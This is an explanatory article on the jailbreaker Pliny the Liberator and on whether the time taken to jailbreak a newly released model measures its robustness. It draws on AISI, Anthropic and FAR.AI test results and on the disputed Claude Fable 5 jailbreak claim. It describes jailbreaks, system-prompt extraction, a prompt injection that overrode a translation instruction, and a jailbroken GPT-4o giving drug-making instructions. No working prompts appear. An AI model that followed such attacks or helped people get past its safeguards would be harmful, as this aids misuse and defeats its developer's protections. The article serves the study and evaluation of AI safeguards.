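# Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak speed as an informal measure of AI model robustness

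## Who is Pliny the Liberator, and how do commentators use the speed of a jailbreak?

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous person who publicly jailbreaks AI models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model such as ChatGPT or Claude to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. Since 2023, Pliny has announced jailbreaks of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others, often within hours of a model's release.

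Writers on AI have turned this regularity into an informal measure of a model's robustness, meaning how well its safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them. The measure is the time to jailbreak, which is the clock time from a model's public release to the first announced jailbreak. They reason that a model jailbroken in an afternoon cannot have had very good safeguards. Nobody runs this as a test with a fixed list of requests and a referee, so these writers draw their conclusions from what Pliny posts.

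### Pliny's public work

Pliny posts on X as @elder_plinius. The name comes from Pliny the Elder, the Roman admiral and naturalist who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius. In an interview with the technology news site VentureBeat (2024), Pliny praised the Roman's curiosity and bravery. At that point Pliny had been jailbreaking models for about nine months, with no earlier experience of breaking software, and did contract work that included some red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). VentureBeat dates Pliny's community on the chat platform Discord to May 2023, which does not quite match the nine months, so the exact start is a little uncertain.

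Pliny posts many of the jailbreaks on X and keeps a public collection of prompts on GitHub. According to the blogger apurvns, in *The Man Who Breaks Every AI in Hours*, more than 10,000 GitHub users have starred the collection, companies have built it into commercial red-teaming tools, and academics cite it as a standard example of expert attacks. The Discord community started with a handful of friends setting each other challenges and, according to apurvns, had over 40,000 members at the time of the undated post.

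Pliny also publishes system prompts, the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation and that users normally don't see. People who never jailbreak models read these too. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, pointed readers to the model's system prompt in *Claude 4 You* and wrote "thanks Pliny as usual".

Pliny's motives are partly temperamental. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," Pliny told VentureBeat, describing each new jailbreak as a personal victory over the researchers and resources on the other side. Pliny has also argued publicly that people should know what current AI can really do, and that developers should remove its restraints to promote transparency and free information and to make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny called public red-teaming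 a service to developers too, because it finds harmful weaknesses while there is still time to patch them. The podcast network TWiT reports a similar argument for publishing system prompts and jailbreak techniques, which is that users benefit from knowing how increasingly influential systems work internally. Pliny accepts that such "danger research" is controversial.

These aims are in tension. Someone who wants developers to fix vulnerabilities and someone who wants them to remove guardrails would both publish jailbreaks, but they would hope for opposite responses. Either way, Pliny is a contestant rather than a neutral examiner, and chooses which model to attack, what to ask it for, and when to announce a success.

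### What there is to break

Developers rely on two main kinds of safeguard, and a jailbreak can mean rather different things depending on which of them it defeats.

Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train it on many example requests with good and bad answers, and it generalises from them, often imperfectly. In December 2024, OpenAI presented a new training method in *Deliberative alignment* and acknowledged that models with extensive safety training still complied with malicious prompts, refused harmless ones and could be jailbroken. OpenAI attributed this partly to the models having to answer instantly, without time to reason through borderline cases, and partly to their having to infer the standards from labelled examples instead of learning the standards directly.

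A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it flags. Because it is separate, it may still block an attacker who has persuaded the main model to comply. But a developer may use classifiers for only a few subjects. Mowshowitz describes those on Claude Opus 4 as targeting a narrow class of material connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that gets the same model to write something obscene therefore only has to overcome the safety training.

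Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A narrow jailbreak works only for one request or a small set of requests, while a universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards for most questions in a restricted domain. The word "jailbroken" in a headline can refer to either kind. When Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its classifiers, it gave them ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered every one in detail, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog.

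Fast jailbreaks predate Pliny's career. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by the end of the first day users had found several ways round its refusals. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observed the following month that whenever a company releases a chatbot, it tries to stop the bot from saying anything offensive and journalists try to trick it into doing so. Alexander compared this with an experiment by the research group Redwood Research, which had tried to train a story-writing AI never to include violence. The training made the AI reluctant to do so, but clever prompters could still find ways to make it.

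So in 2022, a crowd of curious users could break a model on release day without a famous specialist. People also began arguing that day about what the speed proves. One side held that OpenAI had tried hard but had employed nobody inventive enough at breaking things, so the quick jailbreaks revealed a failure of testing. The other side replied that OpenAI's staff very probably knew such tricks would work and released ChatGPT anyway, in which case the quick jailbreaks taught them nothing. Speed alone cannot settle this, but one proposal from the time could have. At release, the developer would publish digital fingerprints of the attacks it already knew about, then reveal the attacks themselves once the public had found them. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had been surprised.

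### A score, a pass mark and a reminder

People interpret Pliny's speed in different ways. It can be used to rank models, so that a model that lasts ten hours counts as more robust than one that lasts an hour. It can also be used as a pass/fail test, in which a decent model is expected to last, say, a day. Or it can be a reminder that the best attacker will get through whatever the developer does, in which case the exact time hardly matters.

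Each use needs different evidence. A score requires times that an analyst can fairly compare across models. A pass mark requires only knowing whether the jailbreak came before the deadline, plus some reason for choosing that deadline. The reminder requires only that the jailbreak happened.

Mowshowitz mostly uses jailbreak speed as a reminder to expect Pliny to succeed. In January 2025, Google upgraded Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Pliny broke it in 24 minutes. In *AI #100* (2025), Mowshowitz found this so unsurprising that he was unsure whether to mention it. He told readers to assume from then on that Pliny does this every time, and to alert him if Pliny ever does not. If a jailbreak is already nearly certain, you learn almost nothing when it happens, and whether it took 24 minutes or 24 hours makes little difference. Only a failure by Pliny would be news. A model that held out would presumably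 impress Mowshowitz, but he plainly did not expect to see one soon.

Mowshowitz took the same view four months later of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter protections than any earlier model. He wrote that if Pliny wants to jailbreak such a system, "then it's happening". It had happened on day one, he added, "at least for the basic stuff", which did not surprise him. He argued that the protections exist to make jailbreaks harder to carry out and easier to detect, not to stop a determined attacker. He was bothered, though, that FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests safeguards, had found a universal jailbreak of the new classifiers in a six-hour test, a result he introduced with "Unfortunately". Pliny was quicker, but Mowshowitz gave more weight to how much the FAR.AI jailbreak unlocked.

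The evidence linking the 24-hour standard to Eliezer Yudkowsky is thin. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, reportedly wrote on X in January 2025 that no AI company could stop Pliny for 24 hours. The report comes from apurvns, who reads the remark as a criticism of the companies, not of Pliny, and applies the standard to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI: "Not one has held for 24 hours." This claim is sweeping, given that apurvns provides clock times only for OpenAI's GPT-4o. apurvns is also loose with details, writing that Pliny extracted plans for nuclear weapons from GPT-4o on release day, whereas VentureBeat, which the post cites, described explicit song lyrics and attempts to diagnose X-ray images.

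If the remark is genuine and was true when Yudkowsky made it, it is a judgement on the whole industry, and a fair one if you think a company with billions of dollars should be able to hold off one person for a day. But if every model fails, nobody can use the pass mark to choose between models or to tell a careful developer from a careless one. In practice it serves the same purpose as the reminder, in a more accusing tone.

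Bruce Schneier, a security expert with a widely read blog, uses a different standard. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) writes in two sentences that Claude Fable 5 was the supposedly safe version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and that this restriction "was bypassed within days". He sets no deadline in hours and objects mainly that the restriction did not hold as promised. He does not name Pliny, though several of his readers do in the comments.

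Whether that is fair depends on what the promise was. Mowshowitz went through Anthropic's published report on the model that same month, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* he summarises the company's position as being that breaking Fable's classifiers is "extremely difficult" but not impossible. On that account Anthropic never said the restriction would stop everyone. A break within days still looks bad for "extremely difficult", at least if the person who managed it was not exceptional. (Schneier's description is slightly off in another way too. Fable 5 is the guarded version of Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview.)

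Schneier's readers split over the same point. One, signing as Doug, treated the jailbreak as a failure and saw hubris in calling a product safe because you have tested it a lot. Another, Matthias Urlichs, replied in effect that Pliny has jailbroken just about every model, so Fable was no surprise. He asked what the break means and answered "not much", because the vast majority of users could not do what Pliny did.

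Mowshowitz would probably agree with Urlichs about Pliny's rarity. In the same June 2026 post, under the heading "Yay UK AISI", Mowshowitz praised the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, for plausibly advancing the worldwide state of the art in jailbreaking "if you exclude Pliny". This places Pliny at the top among attackers, above a state-funded team of specialists, so Pliny's times are closer to the best an attacker can do than to what a typical attacker would need.

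The use of jailbreak speed as a score has surprisingly little support. None of these writers ranks models by how long Pliny took to jailbreak each one. Mowshowitz comes closest when he compares times between models, but those times come from the UK institute's tests. Its testers needed a few hours to get Mythos 5 to answer a single request for help with a cyberattack, and two days to extend this to longer tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Mowshowitz calls that progress because the institute had completely jailbroken earlier systems within a few hours. The comparison has some value because the same team attacked each model with broadly the same aim.

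Pliny has also ranked models by difficulty. When VentureBeat asked which had been hardest, Pliny named those that accept only limited kinds of input, such as voice, and those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, giving DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot as examples. These models were hard to jailbreak because of what the developers had put around them. Pliny listed GPT-4o among the easiest, though it had lasted about four hours after its release. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking later lasted 24 minutes, so treating time as a score would make GPT-4o about ten times as robust as Gemini.

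## How quickly has Pliny broken each new model?

In every case with a usable date, Pliny announced a jailbreak within two days of the model's release, usually on the same day. But there are only a handful of such cases, and a report gives the time of day for both the release and the announcement in only one of them.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a working jailbreak prompt at 2:29 pm, about four hours later, according to VentureBeat. The post had a public timestamp, and anyone could test the prompt in ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it, so the evidence for this case is stronger than for any later one.

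Sixteen days later, Pliny used OpenAI's own tool for building custom chatbots to put a jailbroken GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) describes screenshots in which it gave instructions for making methamphetamine. OpenAI removed the chatbot within a few hours, about as long as Pliny had taken to break the model. But deleting one chatbot is much easier than fixing the weakness behind it. Pliny told VentureBeat that none of the jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that when people reported that a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would make it work again.

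Pliny's most recent dated claim concerns Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* gives the fullest account, including Anthropic's denial, but not the hour of Pliny's post. An empty cell in the table below means that there is no dated report, not that Pliny failed to jailbreak the model.

| Model | Release | Pliny's announcement | What Pliny showed | Developer's response | Quality of the source |
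|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024, about 10:30 am Pacific | Same day, 2:29 pm | Explicit lyrics, attempts to diagnose X-rays | Patched the prompt; later removed Pliny's custom chatbot | Good: VentureBeat gives both times |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | July 2024, no time given | The model ignoring an instruction to translate | | Good on content, poor on timing: Willison |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (upgrade) | January 2025 | 24 minutes after release | | | Second-hand: Mowshowitz's newsletter |
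| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Day one | "The basic stuff" | | Second-hand, no clock time: thezvi |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Within hours | | | Weak: no clock times |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | Screenshots on four sensitive subjects, an alleged system prompt | Denied that the post showed a jailbreak of its safety systems | Good on the dispute, poor on the hour: SecurityWeek |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026, in stages | | | | Release only: Willison |
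| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 | | | | | |

gpt-oss is a slightly odd entry because its weights are public, so anyone can download the model and run it. OpenAI can't patch copies that people already have, and whoever runs a copy decides whether to put a classifier around it. A jailbreak of gpt-oss therefore tests safety training and little else.

The blank cells for GPT-6 Astra are weak evidence that it resisted Pliny, and the blanks in the last row are no better. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own offline tests and a programme of internal and external attacks, so Pliny may have tried and failed. But Pliny posts on X, and those posts mostly reach the written record when a journalist or blogger picks them up. Mowshowitz had stopped finding quick jailbreaks newsworthy long before Astra, so a routine break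 of it could easily have gone unreported.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. When someone asks it about a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, the system automatically switches to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic said its own staff and outsiders had tested these safeguards extensively to make sure the model would not be easy to jailbreak.

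Pliny claimed the next day to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Pliny said that a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny posted several screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, including its instructions on tone, refusals and when to fall back to the other model.

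The most serious allegation is that Fable 5 gave guidance on exploiting low-level software vulnerabilities, the kind of help its guardrails were meant to prevent. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) repeats this allegation, relying on other outlets' reporting, and says only that the output would be worrying "if true at a meaningful level".

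An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that the classifiers keep running when this happens. It also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the example outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent usage, it said, had found no sign of anyone bypassing the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

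The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Getting past a model's own refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, and Anthropic more or less concedes that Pliny did this. The company denies the narrower claim that Pliny beat the classifiers.

Anthropic had already drawn this distinction a year earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted in thezvi, it said the new protections were not meant to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this and asked how a system that can't withhold the formula could withhold the many steps needed for something more dangerous. As he understood the plan, each step would be somewhat unreliable and carry some risk of detection, so an attacker who needed many steps would probably get caught. On that theory, a screenshot of one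 forbidden answer proves very little, although letting the developer decide which failures count also works in the developer's favor.

The remark that some outputs did not come from Fable 5 may describe an honest mistake rather than fakery. Someone could ask Fable 5 a question that trips a classifier, receive an answer from Opus 4.8 and post it believing it came from Fable 5. In that case, the safeguard would have worked as designed. This is only a possible explanation, because Anthropic did not tell SecurityWeek which model had produced the outputs.

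Outsiders could check less of this than they could with GPT-4o. They could compare the text in the screenshots with public sources. They could not see Anthropic's logs, which are the best evidence of which model wrote what, and reproducing the claim meant rebuilding a set-up with several agents instead of pasting in one prompt. They also had very little time, because Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June to comply with a US government order. (0DIN (2026), a vendor of tools for testing AI models, blames Pliny's post for that order, whereas Anthropic traces it to a report by Amazon researchers.)

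The alleged system prompt matters less. Anthropic says it publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from extracting them, so even a perfect copy would not show that a safeguard had failed. VPN Central also notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the prompt is authentic and that such files can be incomplete, altered or out of date.

By the end of the month, Anthropic had changed its language slightly, writing in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far "fit into this minor category". Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets past the classifiers only with requests in what the company calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. The post is mainly about the Amazon finding and never names Pliny. If the reported jailbreaks include the one Pliny claimed, Anthropic had gone from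 saying that there was no real jailbreak to saying that there was a minor one.

According to the same post, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but this was limited evidence of robustness because the public had been able to use the model for only about three days. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had an additional classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The model is therefore harder to attack now than it was when Pliny attacked it, even though its name and release date are the same.

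Reports disagree on how long Pliny took to break Fable 5. Some say under 24 hours, others within 48 hours, and Schneier wrote "within days". A post on 10 June could fit all of these, depending on what time the model was released and what time the post went up. The disagreement hardly matters for judging whether the model lasted a week, but it makes the figure useless for ranking Fable 5 against a model that lasted four hours.

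### What stops the clock

In July 2024, Pliny posted an attack on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had built with a new technique, the instruction hierarchy, to make it follow the system prompt more closely. The system prompt told the model to translate English into French, but Pliny got it to write a haiku in English instead. Willison reasonably concluded that the technique was "clearly not quite there yet". He called the example a prompt injection, meaning text that overrides a developer's instructions to the model. It is a jailbreak only in a loose sense, because developers don't train models to refuse haiku.

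People use "jailbreak" for getting a model to reveal its system prompt, give a drug recipe or help with weapons. If any of these counts, the time to jailbreak depends on whichever is easiest, so a developer could make weapons content much harder to obtain without increasing that time. This may well have happened with Claude Opus 4, since Mowshowitz confirmed only that Pliny could get basic material and did not say how long Pliny took to get past the classifiers, if he did.

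Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. Pliny's published prompts would get the highest score on the last criterion, because anybody can copy them. But a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools is graded CJS-0, however quickly someone found it.

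On this scale, the same output can also become trivial within a few years. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but one that finds it today would score zero because every scanner already detects it. The scale is an early draft that covers only cyberattacks, and Anthropic has an interest in it because it would often spare the company embarrassment. Even so, it measures what the attacker gained, which most jailbreak announcements leave out.

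Screenshots of jailbreaks show that a model answered, but seldom whether the answer was correct. VentureBeat, for instance, did not report whether GPT-4o's X-ray diagnoses were accurate. A model that stops refusing can still get the chemistry of a drug or explosive wrong, and the screenshot would look much the same. Checking such instructions properly would mean following them, which journalists don't do.

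### Which attempts enter the record

Pliny has no obligation to report failures. Suppose Pliny attacked ten models, broke six on the first day and gave up on the other four without reporting it. The public record would contain only six models, all broken on the first day. Slow successes are also likely to go unreported, since a jailbreak three weeks after release is less interesting to announce. Journalists skew the record further by favoring famous models and fast jailbreaks.

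The list probably still favours fast breaks, but nobody can say by how much without knowing which models Pliny tried. Two things may reduce the bias. A prominent model that held out for weeks might attract notice, since Mowshowitz at least is watching for one. Writers also stop reporting quick jailbreaks as they become routine, so fast times are missing from the record as well as slow ones.

A staged release makes it unclear when to start timing a jailbreak. Willison reported that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with ordinary subscribers to follow over the coming days. Timing from 3 September includes days when most attackers have no access, while timing from the wider release gives anyone with early access a head start.

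The time from release to jailbreak also leaves out the work Pliny did before release day. If changing a few words can revive an old prompt, as Pliny says, then the four hours on GPT-4o may have included very little new discovery, and most of the effort may have gone into months of practice on earlier models. This advantage may be shrinking. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks against Claude Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5, although the suspension cut the last test short. Pliny also used several agents on Fable 5, which makes that time harder to compare with earlier ones, because agents working in parallel can make many hours of attempts in one hour.

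### Do new models still fall within hours?

Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking within hours of release, and reportedly did the same with gpt-oss. Pliny jailbroke Claude Opus 4 on its first day. The post about Fable 5 came the day after release, so that jailbreak could have taken anywhere from a few hours to nearly two days. When Pliny announces a jailbreak of a major new model, the announcement tends to come within a day or so of release. Showing that Pliny breaks every new model within hours would require a list of attempts, and no such list exists.

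The times have not clearly lengthened. They went from 24 minutes in January 2025 to about a day in June 2026, but GPT-4o had already lasted four hours in May 2024. There are too few cases, from different developers, to establish a trend. The two Anthropic models are the most comparable, and the difference between "day one" and "the next day" is too small to mean much.

What happened after the announcements is better evidence of change. Users could see that Pliny's GPT-4o prompt worked, and OpenAI patched it. Two years later, Anthropic disputed nearly all of the Fable 5 claim, but not that Pliny had persuaded the model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If Anthropic is right, Pliny's post shows how long the safety training lasted, but the classifiers were still working when the model went offline.

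## How does Pliny's speed compare with measured jailbreak effort?

Professional testers have broken some models faster than Pliny usually does, and have worked on others for days without fully succeeding. The time needed depends heavily on what they ask for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to get it to help with other kinds of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Xander Davies (2025) used these figures to explain why jailbreaking can look easy on Twitter and hard in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards at release. A model may produce a toxic answer on release day and still have the strong biological safeguards its developer claims.

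### What a controlled test settles in advance

The organisers of a controlled test choose the attackers' goal, skill level and access in advance, along with who judges the answers, and they record or estimate the hours worked. In a public race to jailbreak a model, Pliny picks the target and judges the result, and everyone else sees what time it was posted.

For its cyberattack tests of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic designed tasks, such as developing ransomware, that models at the level of its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Fable 5 was capable of the work, so if an attacker failed to get it to do a task, the safeguards were very probably the reason.

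An attacker's access to a model can make jailbreaking easier or harder. AISI breaks models with public weights very quickly, partly because attackers can easily remove the models' refusals, so Pliny's reported success with gpt-oss is unsurprising. By contrast, participants in one of Anthropic's contests could not heavily automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

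Skill is harder to measure. AISI reports expert hours, the working time skilled testers spend before they find a jailbreak, and expects a novice to take far longer. Pliny is also an expert, so AISI's staff are a fairer comparison than the average user.

### The UK AI Security Institute's times

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse requests in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later model took over seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a strong universal jailbreak to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Pliny's screenshots rarely have to meet a comparable standard.

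AISI doesn't name either model, so nobody can compare its times with Pliny's for the same models. It also doesn't say whether one company made both. According to Davies, the latest models from different developers can take from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak, so if different companies made the two models, part of the 40-fold gap could reflect that difference rather than six months of progress.

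Davies credits the improvement mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and much less to models becoming more capable. The evidence comes partly from a public contest that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions. AISI plotted each model's resistance to attack against its score on GPQA, a standard test of capability, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This is evidence against the hope that models will become robust just by becoming more capable, though it doesn't prove that developers' effort explains the rest of the variation.

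If Davies is right, a quick jailbreak mostly reflects how much a developer invested in defending against requests for that kind of content. AISI found that even within a well-defended subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then. Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. Attack time is hard to interpret partly because attackers improve too. The team devised more sophisticated attacks each time developers strengthened their defences, so an hour of its work probably achieves more now than it did two years ago, and the same is presumably true of an hour of Pliny's.

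### Anthropic's classifier trials and public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month contest in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

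Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. That still leaves about 440 successful prompts, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one that works for their purpose.

In a seven-day public test in February 2025, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got answers to all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

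Much of the gap between five days and Pliny's usual few hours comes from how success was defined. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question and only four passing the eighth, so hundreds would have won if a screenshot of one forbidden answer had been enough. Anthropic also gives 339 as its total number of participants, so it may have counted only people who got past the first question.

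Pliny's name is not on Anthropic's list of winners. Mowshowitz had asked readers only weeks earlier to tell him if Pliny ever failed, but Pliny's absence from the list doesn't prove a failure. Anthropic listed only the people who succeeded, so Pliny may have tried and failed or may never have seriously entered the contest.

In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses it found.

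Anthropic's next generation of classifiers did better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes over 1,700 hours of human attacks in which no tester found a universal jailbreak for the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions. The researchers compared systems partly by the shortest time anyone took to discover a vulnerability. This measure is the closest laboratory equivalent of the time to jailbreak because both depend on the fastest attacker, but the researchers organised the attacks and tracked the effort.

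### How long Fable 5 held in testing

Fable 5 is the only model with both a dated claim by Pliny and detailed test results. Anthropic writes in the system card that it expects the model's cyber classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That is a tougher standard than the 24 hours that Yudkowsky reportedly said no company could manage. The table shows how the safeguards performed before release.

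| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyberattack requests, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, perhaps 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
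| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another method | Several narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 |

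According to the system card, AISI attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within hours, its testers got the safeguarded model to answer questions about finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that AISI jailbroke Mythos 5. The difference matters because Mythos 5 without safeguards has no classifiers to defeat.

AISI's result makes Pliny's disputed claim about Fable 5 and low-level software flaws a little more plausible, because it shows that skilled attackers could get single answers of that general kind in less than a day. It can't show that Pliny succeeded.

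After about two more days, AISI's testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a longer malicious task, but could not reliably get it to finish one. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model, so the system card doesn't show whether the safeguards would have lasted the "several days" Anthropic expected.

Mowshowitz took these times as a sign of progress, but AISI warned that they did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness and were not directly comparable with its tests of other models. Its testers had a compressed schedule and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. Even when the same team attacks two models, the times are not necessarily comparable if the task has changed.

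The unnamed partner and AISI used different kinds of attack, which probably explains their different results. The partner's testers tried 30 jailbreaks that were already public, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests. AISI's testers developed their own attack. Anthropic had probably blocked the known jailbreaks but not every new one. If so, someone who copies old prompts would do much worse than Pliny or AISI.

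The bounty results are weaker evidence than 100,000 attempts might suggest. Anthropic inferred the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts, at an average of one every 36 seconds. Both successful jailbreaks were for simpler tasks that have legitimate as well as harmful uses. Participants faced the restrictions on automation and rewinding described above, and most attacked Opus 4.8 running similar but not identical safeguards.

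A thousand hours is also not very long for this kind of search. The 2025 challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If the 2026 safeguards were no better and attackers found universal jailbreaks at the same average rate, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours would still be about 76%. This is only a rough check because the contests covered different subjects under different rules, but it means the absence of a universal jailbreak in the public bounty is weak evidence that the safeguards had improved. The automated attacker's drop from 57% to 5% is better evidence because Anthropic ran the same attacker on the same tasks.

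For Fable 5.1, the successor model, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves room for less serious ones.

### Six hours or forty?

FAR.AI jailbroke Claude Opus 4 in six hours, but the example it publicised concerned a chemical weapon. Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, said that the new protections initially focused exclusively on biological weapons. The six-hour figure therefore may not show how long it takes to break those protections.

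FAR.AI later acknowledged that it had missed the footnote limiting the protections to biology. It eventually got past the biological filters with a general method, which Anthropic patched after FAR.AI reported it. FAR.AI roughly estimated that this work took 40 person-hours, nearly seven times as long as the test that had drawn attention.

Of the times reported for Opus 4, including Pliny's day-one break, only the 40 person-hours measure the protections Anthropic had actually promised.

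### Clock time depends on how many people are trying

Person-hours and clock hours can differ greatly. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours on average to find a certain jailbreak, and the chance of success in the next hour stays the same however long the search has lasted. One attacker then succeeds at a rate of 1/40 per hour. Ten equally skilled people searching independently have a combined rate of 10/40 per hour, so the first break is expected after 40/10 = 4 hours.

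With a hundred people, the expected time falls to 24 minutes, which happens to be how long Pliny took to break Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The model is equally robust in every case, and the attackers together spend an average of 40 person-hours before the first success. Clock time therefore depends on both the model's robustness and the number of people attacking it.

A single fast time may also just be luck. Under the same assumptions, a lone attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within four hours, and a group of ten has about a 63% chance.

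Real attackers share ideas, which can speed up the search, and repeat each other's failures, which wastes effort. If everyone has to spend a day learning how a new system behaves, adding people won't bring the time to the first break below a day. When skill varies widely, that time depends more on the best attacker's skill than on the number of attackers.

Pliny is one person, so timing only Pliny's attempts reduces this problem, but Pliny can still draw on a large Discord community and used several AI agents against Fable 5. The problem is worse if the time is measured to the first jailbreak anyone announces. A famous model attracts more attackers than an obscure one and will tend to be jailbroken sooner, even if its safeguards are just as good.

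In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI measured jailbreak effort in dollars rather than time. Its researchers ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked across every domain cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. A universal jailbreak of Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

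The simplest way to calculate the cost of a jailbreak is to divide total spending by the number of jailbreaks found. In its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI points out that this method counts minor variants of one jailbreak as separate discoveries. If $1,000 of searching found 100 near-copies of one attack, the average would be $10 each, although an attacker might have to spend most of the $1,000 to find the first. FAR.AI therefore also estimates the cost of finding just one jailbreak.

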